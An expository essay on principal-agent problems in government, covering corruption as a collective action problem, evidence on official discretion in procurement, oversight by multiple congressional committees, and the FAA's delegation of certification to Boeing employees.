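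It also matters who chooses to leave agents free. In Burdin, Halliday and Landini's *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, either the principal or a third party with nothing to gain decided whether to set a minimum. Agents gave more when the principal left them free than when the third party did, but they gave about the same under control whoever imposed it. This suggests that agents reward trust more than they punish distrust, so an inspection that the law requires for everybody may cause little resentment, but it also gives principals no opportunity to show trust. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider similarly found in 2012 that a minimum often did no harm when both sides had agreed to it.

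Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign of hidden costs from control. Workers returned favours, but they worked hardest when rewards depended on what they did.

All these experiments measure effort or generosity rather than theft. People may resent supervision more when they are giving a gift, like an agent who gives away 23 of 120 points, than when they are only doing their duty, like a mayor who leaves public money alone. Field studies of officials' autonomy are more relevant to government than games between students.

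Even if most officials are well motivated, principals have to think about the rest. Suppose ten of a hundred officials would each steal $100,000 if inspections stopped. The other ninety would each have to produce over $11,000 of extra work to make up for the loss. An organisation known for trusting its staff may also attract more people who would steal.

Motivated officials also do not always do what their principals want. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2004) model officials who decide whether to build up expertise. Under certain conditions, job security and discretion over policy encourage them to do so, but discretion appeals only to officials who care what the policy is. A legislature that relies on discretion therefore gets experts with their own agendas. Similarly, Besley and Ghatak noted that staff who believe in an organisation's mission may resist a newly elected government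 that wants to change it.

### When everybody expects bribes

Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell argued in 2013 that anti-corruption reforms often fail because they assume an honest principal who only lacks information or power. Their case rests on interviews in Kenya and Uganda, where people condemned corruption but went along with it because they expected everyone else to. In such places, leaders profit from the system they are supposed to police, and a citizen who refuses to pay a bribe loses a service without changing anything. Persson and colleagues therefore regard widespread corruption as a collective action problem, in which most people would be better off if everyone stopped but nobody gains by stopping alone.

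The same customs officers under the same law can become more honest or more corrupt, depending on how many are honest at the start. In a hypothetical office, an officer gains $10,000 from taking bribes and loses $40,000 if punished, and only honest colleagues will report him. If the chance of punishment is half the share of colleagues who are honest, bribery pays when fewer than 50 percent are. An office that starts with 70 percent honest officers will tend to become cleaner, because the expected punishment is $14,000. One that starts with 30 percent will get worse, because the expected punishment is only $6,000.

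Doubling the punishment lowers the tipping point to 25 percent. That would reduce corruption in the office with 30 percent honest officers but not in one with 10 percent, where the expected punishment would still be only $4,000. This could explain why tougher laws often achieve less than expected in very corrupt countries.

The officer still compares G with pF, however, and other people's behaviour determines p, so both diagnoses can be right. Heather Marquette and Caryn Peiffer argued in 2015 that the theories complement each other, and the example supports them. Suppose outside inspectors give every corrupt officer a 30 percent chance of punishment. The expected loss is then $12,000, so bribery stops paying even if no colleague is honest. Once most officers are honest, they can police one another and the inspectors can leave. Under the collective action theory, a few years of intensive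 control may therefore work where a small permanent effort would not.

Hong Kong came close to this. In 1974 the colonial government set up an anti-corruption commission, separate from the police, that reported directly to the governor. After police officers protested in 1977, the governor stopped pursuing most earlier offences. That let many guilty people escape punishment, but it also gave officers a reason to behave honestly from then on, since they no longer had to cover up one another's past offences. Still, the governor was an outsider who didn't depend on the local police for his position. Few countries can bring in such a principal, so Persson and colleagues' question of who will start the push remains hard to answer.

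### Where the four views disagree

The four views overlap, and most of their supporters would accept that an agent with no limits and no oversight is dangerous. They differ more on what happens when one condition changes:

| View | Does more power bring more abuse? | Do more principals weaken control? | Does closing the information gap help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take what they can | Yes, because there is more to take | A large, scattered public is weak against a small, organised group | Yes, a great deal |
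| Principals control by design | Not necessarily, if they set sensible limits in advance | Yes, if each has a veto, though more people can also raise an alarm | Yes, but one-sided complaints can distort decisions |
| The number of principals matters | Yes, even when voters are united and well informed | Yes if they compete or leave the work to others, no if each can act alone | Usually, and it removes much of the harm from divided control |
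| Tight control can be the danger | Not if independence protects honest officials from dishonest principals | Perhaps, but the resulting autonomy can be useful | Only if somebody honest will act on it, and not if the problem is a broken promise |

The hardest case to interpret when judging the effect of power is an agency that gains discretion and then performs worse. Under the second view, this can happen even when the extra discretion was the right choice, as with the flood barrier. A fairer test would compare officials who do similar work but have different amounts of freedom. It would also have to separate freedom over money from protection against dismissal, because the fourth view supports such protection much more than financial freedom.

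The disagreement about principals is partly about values. An agency that can play Congress off against the president looks out of control to one writer and safely independent to another. Researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by measuring bribes, prices or missing materials instead of how often the agency obeys.

The two views differ most clearly on the effect of information. If a government publishes audits of its mayors, the first view predicts less theft, because mayors can no longer rely on secrecy. If Persson and colleagues are right, audits in a very corrupt country may only confirm what voters already believed about all politicians, and the mayors may carry on as before.

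## Does more power in an agent's hands lead to more abuse?

Comparing agents in similar jobs can show whether power leads to abuse only if the differences in their power are unrelated to their honesty. Corrupt mayors may be good at attracting money, for instance, so a correlation between large budgets and theft would be weak evidence that large budgets cause theft. Economists have found or created fairer tests for two kinds of power, the money an agent controls and the freedom to decide how to use it.

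### More money for the same job

Brazil's federal government shares revenue among towns according to population brackets, and these transfers provide about 40 percent of municipal revenue. A town of 10,189 people is entitled to a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state, although the two are otherwise much alike. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2009) compared towns on either side of seven such thresholds, using reports from federal audits of towns chosen by lottery. Some towns received more or less than the formula entitled them to, so the researchers relied only on the differences in money that the formula produced.

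Brollo and colleagues measured corruption in two ways. The broad measure included irregularities that might have been bad administration, and 79 percent of mayors had at least one. The narrow measure included only severe cases, such as fraud, favouritism and inflated invoices, which auditors found in the administrations of 46 percent of mayors. In the 2012 version of the study, a 10 percent increase in transfers raised the broad figure by 4.7 percentage points and the narrow figure by 7.3. Their 2013 article also concludes that larger transfers increase corruption.

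As mayors' budgets grew, they misused a larger share of the money, not just a larger amount. The same 10 percent increase raised the share of audited money involved in severe violations by 0.88 percentage points, from an average of about 2.1 percent. Most of the audited projects drew on other federal funds, so the extra abuse was not confined to the extra money.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see the services they receive but not what the mayor takes. The services are

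g = θ(τ − r)

where τ is the budget, r is what the mayor takes and θ is the mayor's competence, which voters try to judge from the services. Suppose they expect any mayor to take 1 million reais and this one takes 1.5 million. With a budget of 10 million, services are worth 8.5θ instead of 9θ, and the mayor looks about 5.6 percent less competent than he is. With a budget of 20 million, they are worth 18.5θ instead of 19θ, and he looks only 2.6 percent less competent. The same theft does less than half the damage to his reputation.

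A larger budget therefore affects both sides of the condition G > pF. It increases the amount the mayor can take and makes voters less likely to punish the mayor for taking it.

If this explanation is right, voters should also be more forgiving of exposed corruption in towns that receive larger transfers. Because of the lottery, some audit reports came out before an election and others after it, so the effect of exposure on re-election could be measured. When a report came out before the election, an extra 1.84 points in the share of money tied to severe violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 points, half the average rate. An extra 1.3 million reais in transfers reduced that drop by 3.4 points.

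Larger transfers also seemed to change who ran for office. A 10 percent increase in transfers lowered the share of challengers with a degree by 2.7 percentage points and raised the incumbent's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points. This fits the idea that rents attract people with less to lose. But Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, used a smaller sample and found no clear effect on challengers' education or re-election, though he still found the effect on severe corruption.

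Jiang also followed the same towns over time and found that those receiving more than their entitlement had less corruption on the broad measure. This comparison is weaker because a government may send extra money to towns it trusts. The result for severe corruption remains the safest to rely on.

The extra money also did some good. Brollo and colleagues cite Stephan Litschig's work on the same transfers in the 1980s, which found that they increased spending on schools and improved literacy. A town can have both better schools and a more corrupt mayor, and its residents may reasonably prefer that to an honest mayor without the extra money.

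### Power in the laboratory

Researchers can randomly assign powers to students in an experiment, which they cannot do with mayors. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made 162 Swiss business students the leaders of other students in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190, with points worth real money. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50, which reduced the follower's points by 60.

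Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and cost the followers 180. Both changes made leaders more likely to choose an option that harmed their followers:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

*Predicted chance that a leader chose a harmful option.*

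Power as such may not have caused the increase. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain, so leaders had a bigger temptation as well as a wider choice. Because the followers' combined loss stayed at six points for every five the leader gained, a leader with three followers took only a third as much from each of them for the same gain. Leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. That would still matter for government, as the small bribes on the roads in Aceh show.

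The game also leaves out almost everything that normally restrains an official. Each leader made one anonymous decision, and the followers could not complain, vote or leave. The leaders therefore had no chance of being punished, and Bendahan and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound. The experiment shows how many people will take what they can when they can't be punished, but not whether power makes an official better at avoiding punishment, or how the same leaders would behave if they faced an election in a year.

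A second experiment was somewhat more realistic. Participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the harmful option. The leaders knew this, and then made fifteen decisions, during which a randomly chosen group gained more followers and later the extra option. Students who scored higher for honesty on a personality test did less harm at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Choosing honest people may therefore reduce abuse less than their early conduct in office suggests. Harm was greatest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though this finding needs to be replicated because the study had only 168 leaders.

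### Freedom to choose a supplier

A mayor who has to accept the lowest bid for a road has less power than a mayor with the same budget who can choose any bidder. Many governments let officials choose suppliers fairly freely for small contracts but impose stricter procedures for large ones, so economists can study what happens when the size threshold changes.

In 2011 Hungary let public bodies choose which bidders to invite for contracts expected to cost less than 25 million forints, about $90,000. Before that, they usually had to hold an open auction. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that contracts immediately began to cluster just below the limit. Some officials evidently bought less to avoid an auction, and they were willing to give up more of a contract's value when a politically connected firm was bidding.

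This behaviour makes the effect of discretion harder to measure. Firms that won contracts just below the limit were about 32 percent less productive than those that won just above it, but officials with poor or corrupt habits had deliberately moved their contracts below the limit. After allowing for this, Szucs estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 6 to 8 percent and led officials to choose firms that were 10 to 12 percent less productive. In the version published in 2024, Szucs again found higher prices and less productive suppliers, and showed that firms connected to the governing party benefited.

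Palguta and Pertold (2017) found similar behaviour among Czech officials. Contracts bunched just below new limits, and those that officials had manipulated were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. In *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Baránek and Titl (2024) estimate that favouring politically connected firms added 6 percent of a contract's estimated cost to its price, with no gain in quality. The added cost was lower where a higher level of government also supervised the purchase.

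Taking discretion away does not fully undo the damage. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied two later Czech reforms of construction contracts. When the government restricted discretion, prices fell, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms. When it extended discretion, prices did not change. Officials determined to help a friend can perhaps do so under strict rules too, for example by writing the specifications to suit one bidder.

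American evidence, by contrast, suggests that giving officials more discretion can improve results. Federal officials can use simplified procedures for purchases below a limit, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2021) also found bunching below the limit, but contracts under the stricter rules had more cost overruns, delays and terminations. Carril estimated that complying with the rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract, or 8.5 percent of a $150,000 purchase. The rules also discouraged some purchases, since raising the limit led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year.

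The two countries therefore seem to need opposite reforms. Szucs put the best limit for Hungary at about $21,000, less than a quarter of the actual limit, while Carril put the best limit for the United States at $345,000, more than twice the limit that applied from 2011. Carril took the government's point of view, so his figure doesn't account for purchases that agencies value more than taxpayers do.

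### When the freedom is worth the risk

Carril's explanation is that most American purchasing officials want what their agencies want. He estimated that such officials handled over 82 percent of purchases. He could not observe their motives, so he inferred the figure from how much contracts worsened when officials lost discretion.

Whether discretion saves money depends on the share of officials who are dishonest. Suppose an honest official with discretion saves 5 percent compared with following the rules, and a dishonest one wastes 20 percent. If 18 percent of officials are dishonest, discretion saves 4.1 percent through the honest ones and loses 3.6 percent through the others, a net gain of 0.5 percent. If 40 percent are dishonest, it saves 3 percent and loses 8, a net loss of 5 percent. The break-even share is 20 percent. The same principle applies in the flood-barrier example, where the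 town should allow less freedom as the conflict of interest grows.

The break-even point also depends on how much damage a dishonest official can do. If an official with discretion still has to consider several competing firms, the waste might fall from 20 percent to 8. Discretion would then be worthwhile even if up to 38 percent of officials were dishonest.

Something like this appears to have happened in Italy. In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) linked more than 200,000 public works auctions to a confidential list of people Italy's domestic intelligence agency suspected of corruption. Firms with a suspect among their owners or top staff won 17 percent of the contracts. These firms were no more likely to win when officials chose whom to invite than when bidding was open to everyone. But they were 1.9 percentage points more likely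 to win when officials invited fewer firms than the law required. They were also 1 point more likely to win when officials could weigh quality against price, as Tirole's argument would predict.

Italy then let officials invite bidders for larger contracts, raising the limit from €300,000 to €1 million by 2011. The share of auctions held this way rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues calculated that the change increased the number of suspect winners by only about 0.05 percent, while the procedure reduced delays by 14 percent. In the version published in 2025, they concluded that competition may let governments benefit from discretion while limiting abuse.

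These figures probably understate the risk, because a corrupt firm that never attracted the agency's attention counts as clean. Suspected officials were 2.9 points more likely than their colleagues to choose the risky procedures, yet towns with at least one suspected official used those procedures less often, probably because somebody higher up had noticed the problem and restricted discretion there. A researcher who compared only towns could therefore wrongly conclude that discretion keeps officials honest.

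Hoekman and Tas (2024) found in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes in Europe* that tighter restrictions on officials' discretion went with higher contract prices across 33 European countries. The restrictions may have raised prices by discouraging bidders or preventing officials from making sensible choices. But if governments impose more rules where officials are already wasteful, strict rules and high prices would appear together even if the rules were helping.

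Politicians may still grant too little discretion, because voters hear about bribes but rarely about delays in public works. Decarolis and colleagues think this happened in Italy before the reform.

### Taking power from the supervisor

Giving one official more discretion usually means taking it from another, who may have been misusing it. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, with 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for government offices. Government accountants had to approve these purchases before the suppliers could be paid. The provincial government shifted some authority from the accountants to a randomly chosen group of the officials, and prices fell by 9 percent with no loss of quality.

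The savings were largest where the accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more, and one who has to pay the accountant to hurry will charge more still. The researchers also offered some officials bonuses for good purchasing. These worked mainly where the accountant did not cause delays, because an official can't do much to earn a bonus if somebody else is blocking the purchase.

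This is consistent with the Hungarian result. In Hungary, officials gained the freedom to decide which firms could compete, which is worth money to those firms. In Pakistani Punjab, officials mainly gained freedom from an accountant who could obstruct them. The reform also reduced the accountant's power, so describing it only as an increase in discretion would be misleading.

Sarah Brierley's research on local government in Ghana, which Decarolis and colleagues cite, found that officials were more likely to help politicians act corruptly when the politicians had more control over them. Politicians exercised that control partly by threatening to transfer officials to undesirable posts.

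Discretion can also be valuable because the agent knows where to look. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had too few staff to inspect every factory as often as the rules required. In their experiment, a random group of factories received the full number of inspections. These factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters among them or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

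The researchers concluded that inspectors had already been using their discretion to target the worst polluters. Most of the added visits went to factories whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish heavily. Discretion also lets inspectors spare their friends, but in Gujarat replacing their judgment with a rule seems to have done more harm than good.

Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found a similar pattern in Nigeria, where government organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed a larger share of their public projects. They compared 4,700 projects, such as wells and schools, using engineers' independent records of how much of each was finished. 38 percent had never begun. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy went with an 18 percent higher completion rate, whereas the same increase in incentives and monitoring went with a 14 percent lower one.

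This evidence is weaker than the Pakistani experiment, because governments may give competent organisations more autonomy and watch failing ones more closely. Completion is also an imperfect measure of honesty, since a finished well may still have cost twice what it should. But when a project takes public money and never starts, the public gets nothing for its money, so the Nigerian results are hard to explain with a theory that equates discretion with abuse.

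### Splitting power among several agents

Dividing power among several weaker officials can increase abuse. In Shleifer and Vishny's permit example, the total bribe rose from $50 to about $67 when a firm needed permits from two officials instead of one.

The same reasoning predicts what happens when some of the officials leave. If a firm needs permits from n officials who set their bribes separately, each charges 100/(n + 1) dollars and the total is

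100n / (n + 1)

With three officials, each charges $25 and the firm pays $75. If one leaves, the other two raise their prices to about $33 each and the firm pays $67. The firm therefore saves $8 rather than the $25 that the third official charged.

Olken and Barron tested this in Aceh. Under a peace agreement signed in 2005, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province while the researchers' observers were riding in trucks there. Many checkpoints closed, and officers at the remaining ones demanded larger bribes, which took back part of what drivers would otherwise have saved. Bribes rose even on the part of the route in neighbouring North Sumatra, which the withdrawal did not affect, probably because the closures in Aceh left drivers with more money to pay there.

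Bribes also rose as trucks approached their destination, because a driver who had already paid at a dozen checkpoints lost more by turning back. Officers near the end of the route therefore had more power than those near the start, despite having the same rank and legal authority.

Closing checkpoints reduces the total drivers pay in bribes, but the last remaining officer can still charge a monopoly price. A second road would lower bribes further, because officers on the two roads would undercut each other, as officials do when each can issue the same permit.

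Dividing control over public money may still make theft harder, for example by requiring a second signature. Reformers who merge offices to stop officials from extorting citizens should therefore avoid giving the new office sole control of its accounts.

### How much power the law allows

American courts also set limits on what Congress can delegate. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has asked whether a law gives the executive an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has struck down laws for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935.

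In June 2025 the Court rejected another such challenge, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, among others. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much telecommunications companies must contribute, and the companies generally pass the cost on to their customers. The challengers argued that Congress had given the Commission a power to tax without setting a rate or a ceiling. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law's requirement to raise "sufficient" money for specified purposes was enough of a limit, because it ruled out raising too much as well as too little.

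A fixed ceiling, like the tax limits that Brennan and Buchanan favoured, would have restrained a greedy commission but also an honest one facing higher costs. The Court's approach gives the commission more room to respond, but somebody has to decide what is sufficient, and the commission knows more about that than most judges do.

The Court was stricter about a much larger power in February 2026. President Trump had used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled, again by six to three, that the law did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it grants powers of such economic importance, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Congress can still grant more tariff power if it does so explicitly,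 but the ruling makes it harder for a president to claim vast powers based on general wording in an old law.

Export controls give the government a power over trade that can become a power over who may offer a product at all. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that AI companies in the US now face a licensing system in practice. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

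There is a reasonable case for giving officials this much freedom. They may learn of a danger only days before a release, and an ordinary regulation can take a year or more to write. Congress also can't list in advance every harmful thing a future model might do. The theory of bounded delegation supports wide discretion when the principal knows so little about what the agent will face. A 19-day withdrawal is also easier to reverse than the misuse of a dangerous model.

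On the other hand, an official who can take a company's best product off the market has something very valuable to trade. To get the product back, the company might offer political support or favourable terms, or keep quiet about a decision it thinks unlawful. A rival would gain from the delay and might lobby to extend it. Outsiders would struggle to tell any of this from a sincere judgment about national security, especially if the evidence is secret, and the withdrawal alone doesn't show that anyone abused the power.

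The Italian experience suggests that the government could keep the ability to act quickly while limiting how officials use it. For example, it might publish the grounds on which it can stop a release and apply them to every company. It might also let a withdrawal lapse after a few weeks unless a court that can see the secret evidence extends it.

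## Do more principals mean more abuse or less?

Every American federal agency answers to at least four congressional committees, two in each chamber, and most answer to more. Clinton, Lewis and Selin, in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, asked agency executives whether Congress or the president had more influence over policy. In 2007 and 2008 they tried to survey everyone who ran or administered a federal programme, and 2,225 people from 128 agencies replied. The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence its executives thought Congress had compared with the president.

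### What the executives reported

Each executive rated the influence of the White House and of congressional committees on the same five-level scale. Clinton and colleagues subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's, giving a score from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House dominates completely). The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six bands: 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, and 9 or more.

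Each step up in the number of committees, for instance from 1–2 to 3–4, was associated with a rise of 0.22 in the White House's relative influence. Going from no committees to nine or more is five steps, which corresponds to a rise of about 1.1. That is roughly the difference between an agency where both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one where Congress has only "some". The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 95 agencies, and the true rise per step could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.44.

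An agency with many different tasks will attract many committees, and that variety alone may make it hard for Congress to control. Clinton and colleagues allowed for this, and for whether the agency's work mattered to President Bush's agenda. They also compared executives within the same agency, which rules out explanations that apply to the whole agency. At the Defense Department, for example, people in the more political offices reported seven or eight committees, while those in offices such as logistics reported three or four. Within agencies, each step added only about 0.07, so some of the larger figure may reflect other differences between agencies.

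The cause might also run the other way, with Congress assigning more committees to agencies where the president is already strong. Clinton and colleagues doubt this because House and Senate rules largely fix which committees oversee what, and they saw no sign that Congress had changed those rules in response to the president. They also found no sign that executives reported more committees where White House involvement or the number of political appointees was growing. These tests can't rule out that Congress added committees over several decades to agencies that presidents cared about.

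The survey measures who has influence, not how much abuse there is. An agency that ignores Congress and follows the president may be honest, while one that obeys congressional committees may be handing out favours to their members' districts. The survey also covers a single Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. Congress might have had less reason to compete for influence if the same party had held both branches.

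### Who oversees Homeland Security?

In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks urged Congress to create a single point of oversight for homeland security in each chamber. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees had some authority over the Department of Homeland Security by 2010. In a survey, the department's executives reported an average of seven or eight active committees, among the highest averages recorded. This is far below 108 partly because the question left out subcommittees and partly because each executive deals with only some of the committees.

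Clinton and colleagues' larger estimate implies that cutting those seven or eight committees to three or four would produce a shift of about 0.44 points towards Congress, less than half the difference between "a good bit" and "some". Consolidation might save the department a great deal of time, but it probably wouldn't give Congress much more control.

Congress has not carried out the commission's plan. The main Senate committee's authority still rests partly on a 2004 resolution, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*, which covers 2025 and 2026. That resolution left the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, airport security and much of immigration to other committees. The House also divides the work. Before it became law in 2018, a bill on the department's campaign against human trafficking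 went to both the House homeland security and judiciary committees.

Members of Congress have good reason to keep things this way, because a seat on a committee with authority over the department can help them get security grants, visas or disaster relief for people at home. But the arrangement reduces Congress's collective influence over what the department does. In 1993 a joint committee considered matching committees to agencies, but decided that the executive branch should reorganise first. It had needed three studies, including a telephone survey of agency staff, to work out which committees oversaw which agencies.

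### Agencies that recruit more overseers

Agencies can also increase the number of their principals. Napolio (2025) argues in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* that they sometimes do this on purpose, by issuing a rule jointly with another agency. If the Department of Homeland Security acts alone, a bill to overturn its rule goes to one committee in each chamber. If it acts with the Department of Energy, the bill will probably go to four committees, and any of them can block it.

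Suppose an agency sets a safety standard at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its House committee wants 60 and its Senate committee wants 70, so both would pass a bill to raise the standard to 60. The agency then brings in a partner whose Senate committee wants 35. That committee would rather keep the standard at 40 than raise it to 60, so it blocks the bill. A partner whose committee wanted 65 would not have protected the agency from the bill, although the extra committee might still have made the others less inclined to investigate.

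Napolio tested this on 32 agencies (496 possible pairs) over 24 years. Agencies were more likely to team up when doing so brought in committees that disagreed with the committees already overseeing them. Agencies also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as shared expertise, but those alone wouldn't explain why the committees' views mattered.

This makes Clinton and colleagues' result harder to interpret. They checked whether presidential influence attracts committees, but not whether agencies that want to escape Congress seek more committees. If some do, the agencies' strategy explains part of the link between many committees and weak congressional influence.

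### Do larger electorates suffer more corruption?

Voters in larger electorates similarly tend to leave the work to others. Suppose a mayor steals $100,000, and anyone who spends $200 worth of time checking the accounts will discover it. In a town of 400 voters, the theft costs each voter $250, so checking is worthwhile even for someone acting alone. In a town of 4,000, it costs each voter only $25, so nobody checks. But each voter pays less for oversight in a larger town. An auditor paid $4,000 a year would cost each voter $10 in the small town and $1 in the large one.

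The evidence does not show that either effect is generally stronger. Several early comparisons found more corruption in larger countries, but Stephen Knack and Omar Azfar showed in 2003 that this was probably due to which countries were rated. The usual corruption ratings came from firms that advise international investors. These firms rated nearly all large countries but only the small ones that investors found attractive, which tended to be well governed. The relationship disappeared in data that covered more small countries.

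Comparing towns within a country is not much easier. In Brazil, larger towns receive larger federal transfers, which raise corruption on their own. A researcher who found more theft in larger towns would have to separate the effect of more voters from the effect of more money. The experiment with Swiss students, in which leaders did more harm when they had three followers instead of one, doesn't help much either, because the followers had no vote.

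How voters judge politicians may matter more than how many voters there are. In a 2013 study of Italy, Tommaso Nannicini and three colleagues looked at two signs of misconduct by members of parliament: whether prosecutors had asked to proceed against them, and how often they missed votes. They measured how civic-minded each electoral district was by its blood donations, because donors give to strangers and get nothing back. Voters punished misconduct considerably more in districts where people gave more blood.

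Nannicini and colleagues explain this with a model close to Ferejohn's. Civic-minded voters judge a politician by what he does for everyone, while others judge him by what he does for their own group and will forgive corruption if he looks after them. The result fits Ferejohn's argument that voters keep control by using a common standard, but it doesn't prove it. The Italian districts with more blood donors also tended to be richer and to have more newspaper readers, who may simply have known more about their politicians.

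### When the principals are governments

International organisations have fewer principals than a town does, and those principals are countries. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the staff design and propose loans, and the member governments vote on them. Mark Copelovitch studied IMF lending to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003, concentrating on the five largest shareholders: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. He measured their interest in a borrower partly by how much their banks had lent to it. The five largely got the loans they wanted when their interests were strong and similar, and the staff had more freedom when those interests were weak or conflicting.

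The number of principals was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. More freedom for the staff also doesn't necessarily mean more abuse. Governments that agree on a generous loan may be using the IMF to rescue their own banks, in which case the principals, rather than the staff, are misusing the organisation.

In 2003 Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney reached a compatible conclusion about the World Bank. In the 1980s environmental groups criticised the Bank for financing dams and roads that destroyed forests. The United States, its largest shareholder, pressed for change but could not impose it alone. After enough other members agreed, the Bank's board adopted reforms, and the Bank's lending shifted towards environmental projects.

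Tamar Gutner objected in 2005 that the Bank's record was worse than its lending figures suggested. Members had told it to protect the environment but still expected it to approve large loans quickly, and its staff had more to gain from the loans. Her account suggests that principals can agree on a formal instruction and still leave an agent with conflicting demands. The number of governments that voted for a reform is weak evidence of whether they also changed what the staff gain by following it.

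### Inspectors whom the manufacturer pays

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, members of one unit inspect aircraft and approve designs for the FAA, while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA gains engineers who know the aircraft well, without having to hire them. But each engineer has two principals, who may want opposite things when an aircraft is late.

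Suppose an inspector expects to lose $30,000 in pay and promotion if she refuses to approve an aircraft that doesn't meet the rules. If she approves it, there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will find out and end her career, which would be as bad as losing $400,000. The expected punishment is $20,000, so she approves it. The FAA could deter her by raising the chance of detection above 7.5 percent or by limiting how much the company can penalize her for refusing. If refusing cost her only $15,000, the existing 5 percent chance would be enough.

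The best-known investigation of this arrangement followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published a report on how the aircraft was approved. The committee had obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

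The committee also found that Boeing had withheld information. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. Boeing also had a financial incentive to make the MAX seem familiar, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Its staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid extra scrutiny and training.

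Giving all the work to government inspectors might not have prevented this. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so the company influenced the regulator as well as its own employees. The committee also blamed design mistakes and commercial pressure, so pressure on the inspectors may not have been decisive.

The problem extended beyond the MAX's designers. In 2020 the FAA alleged that at least four managers had pressured or interfered with its representatives at Boeing's South Carolina factory, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety* (2020). Later that year, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say over who joins the unit and set penalties for managers who interfere. Boeing moved the unit's members under separate management. An expert panel found in 2024 that this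 had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's poor oversight and ineffective FAA inspections and audits, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had determined did not meet the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. A new 737 MAX sells for tens of millions of dollars, so a fine of this size is unlikely to deter the company by itself. The threat of losing the right to certify its own aircraft is probably a stronger deterrent.

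The FAA had already carried out that threat. It took over the final airworthiness checks on new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and on 787s in 2022. From late September 2025, it let Boeing's inspectors issue the airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks with its own. Both groups reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back responsibility for all the certificates, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Government inspectors still oversee the factories, and the FAA says they can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

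Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it compared the two groups on the same kinds of aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them and had much to gain from a good result, so its managers had less reason than usual to pressure anyone to sign. The test also couldn't reveal defects that both groups missed.

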